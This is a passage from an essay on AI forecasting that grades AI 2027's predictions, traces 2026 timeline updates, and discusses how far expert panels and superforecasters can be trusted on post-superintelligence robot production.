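The examples in the table are hand-picked, but they suggest a pattern. Forecasters underestimated the speed of progress in software and in solar panels, which factories make in enormous numbers. They overestimated it for robotaxis, which had to be safe among strangers, for NEOM, which had to attract residents and investors, and for the molecular machine, which nobody knew how to build. If the pattern holds after ASI, robot production might grow faster than forecast, as solar panels did, while permission to use robots in homes and streets might come later than forecast, as robotaxis did.

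Even solar capacity doubled only about every two years between 2009 and 2016, much more slowly than some forecasts of robot production require. The robot economy in *AI 2027*, for example, doubles in less than eight months. So even when a forecast is far too cautious, the most extreme alternative may still be far from the truth.

### How *AI 2027* has scored so far

*AI 2027* contains enough dates and numbers for its authors to grade it. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the things they could measure was about 65% of the predicted speed. By July, with more data, they thought it was closer to 75%.

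The scenario's individual predictions varied a lot in accuracy. It had AI scoring 85% on a coding test by mid-2025, but the best model managed 74.5%. It had OpenAI's fictional counterpart earning $18 billion a year by the end of 2025, and OpenAI earned about $20 billion. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. The leading companies were at most about two months apart, instead of the predicted three to nine.

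The overall score depends partly on how the graders combine such results. Averaging all 15 numerical predictions gives 75% instead of 65%, but seven of them concern computing power and would dominate the average. The AI Futures Project also had to correct an error in its published graph of the length of coding tasks AI can complete. Progress was 66% as fast as on that graph and 104% as fast as in the model behind it.

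AI Futures Project's forecasts of when AI will reach each stage moved later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that the forecasts moved slightly earlier again in August.

The largest change came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo had given this only an even chance before 2029. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task by the end of 2027, close to the original scenario's schedule.

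The evidence that most influenced Lifland and colleagues was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, so Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, about five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. But METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. At the lower end, AI alone would have made progress only about 1.2 times as fast, and there would be much less reason to change the forecast.

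All the graded predictions concern AI, the companies that make it and the people who use it, so they don't test what *AI 2027* claims about robots and factories. In the scenario, the special economic zones don't open until mid-2028. Even if every prediction about AI ability came true, the claim that a superintelligence could convert factories five times faster than wartime America did would still be a guess.

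Another detailed forecast, Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, has a similarly mixed record so far. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026), one person's grading of the forecast's major predictions, rates three as on track and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. Two are still open, and two are too early to grade.

Forecasts of robot production could provide some of the missing evidence. Denain and Rivière released a series of robotics questions with Metaculus alongside their April 2026 report. People who correctly predict how many robots factories make over the next few years will deserve some trust when they forecast what might happen after ASI. But their record would come from factories that people run, so it couldn't show how much faster an ASI would make robots.

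### How much weight a panel deserves

Averaging many forecasts removes errors that differ from person to person, but it doesn't remove errors that everyone shares. If the individual errors are independent, the average forecast has an expected squared error of:

b² + s²/n

Here b is the error everyone shares, s measures how widely individual errors are spread, and n is the number of forecasters. Suppose people tend to predict a date ten years too late, and their errors have a spread of 20 years. The average of 100 forecasts will typically miss by about 10.2 years, and asking 10,000 people reduces that only to about 10.

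More than 1,000 researchers took part in the December 2024 survey, but their median forecast about mathematics was about 28 years too late. A larger sample would hardly have helped, because most of them were wrong in the same direction.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems by 2040. These are famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median doesn't show how divided the experts were, since a quarter of them gave at least 81% and another quarter gave 30% or less.

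Murphy and colleagues also found that most of the panel's forecasts were far more conservative than AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The panel now seems to have been too cautious about AI ability, but that doesn't show that economists are too cautious about growth. Those economists mention adoption delays, infrastructure and the effects of past technologies, and better results on mathematics tests provide little evidence about any of these.

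Superforecasters have the best claim to general forecasting skill, but they earned their reputation mostly on political questions that resolved within months or a few years. They could learn from their mistakes and from many similar events. Nobody has had that kind of practice with the aftermath of superintelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes the same point about experts, who can't have a track record on AGI however much they know about today's systems.

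A panel's forecast is a reasonable starting point for someone who hasn't studied the question, and anyone with an extreme view has a reason to look for what the others might know. The researchers' 20% chance of a tenfold speed-up within two years is good evidence that people in the field don't find the idea absurd, but much weaker evidence that the right number is 20% rather than 5% or 50%. A forecaster who has modelled how long factories and experiments take could reasonably arrive at a very different number.
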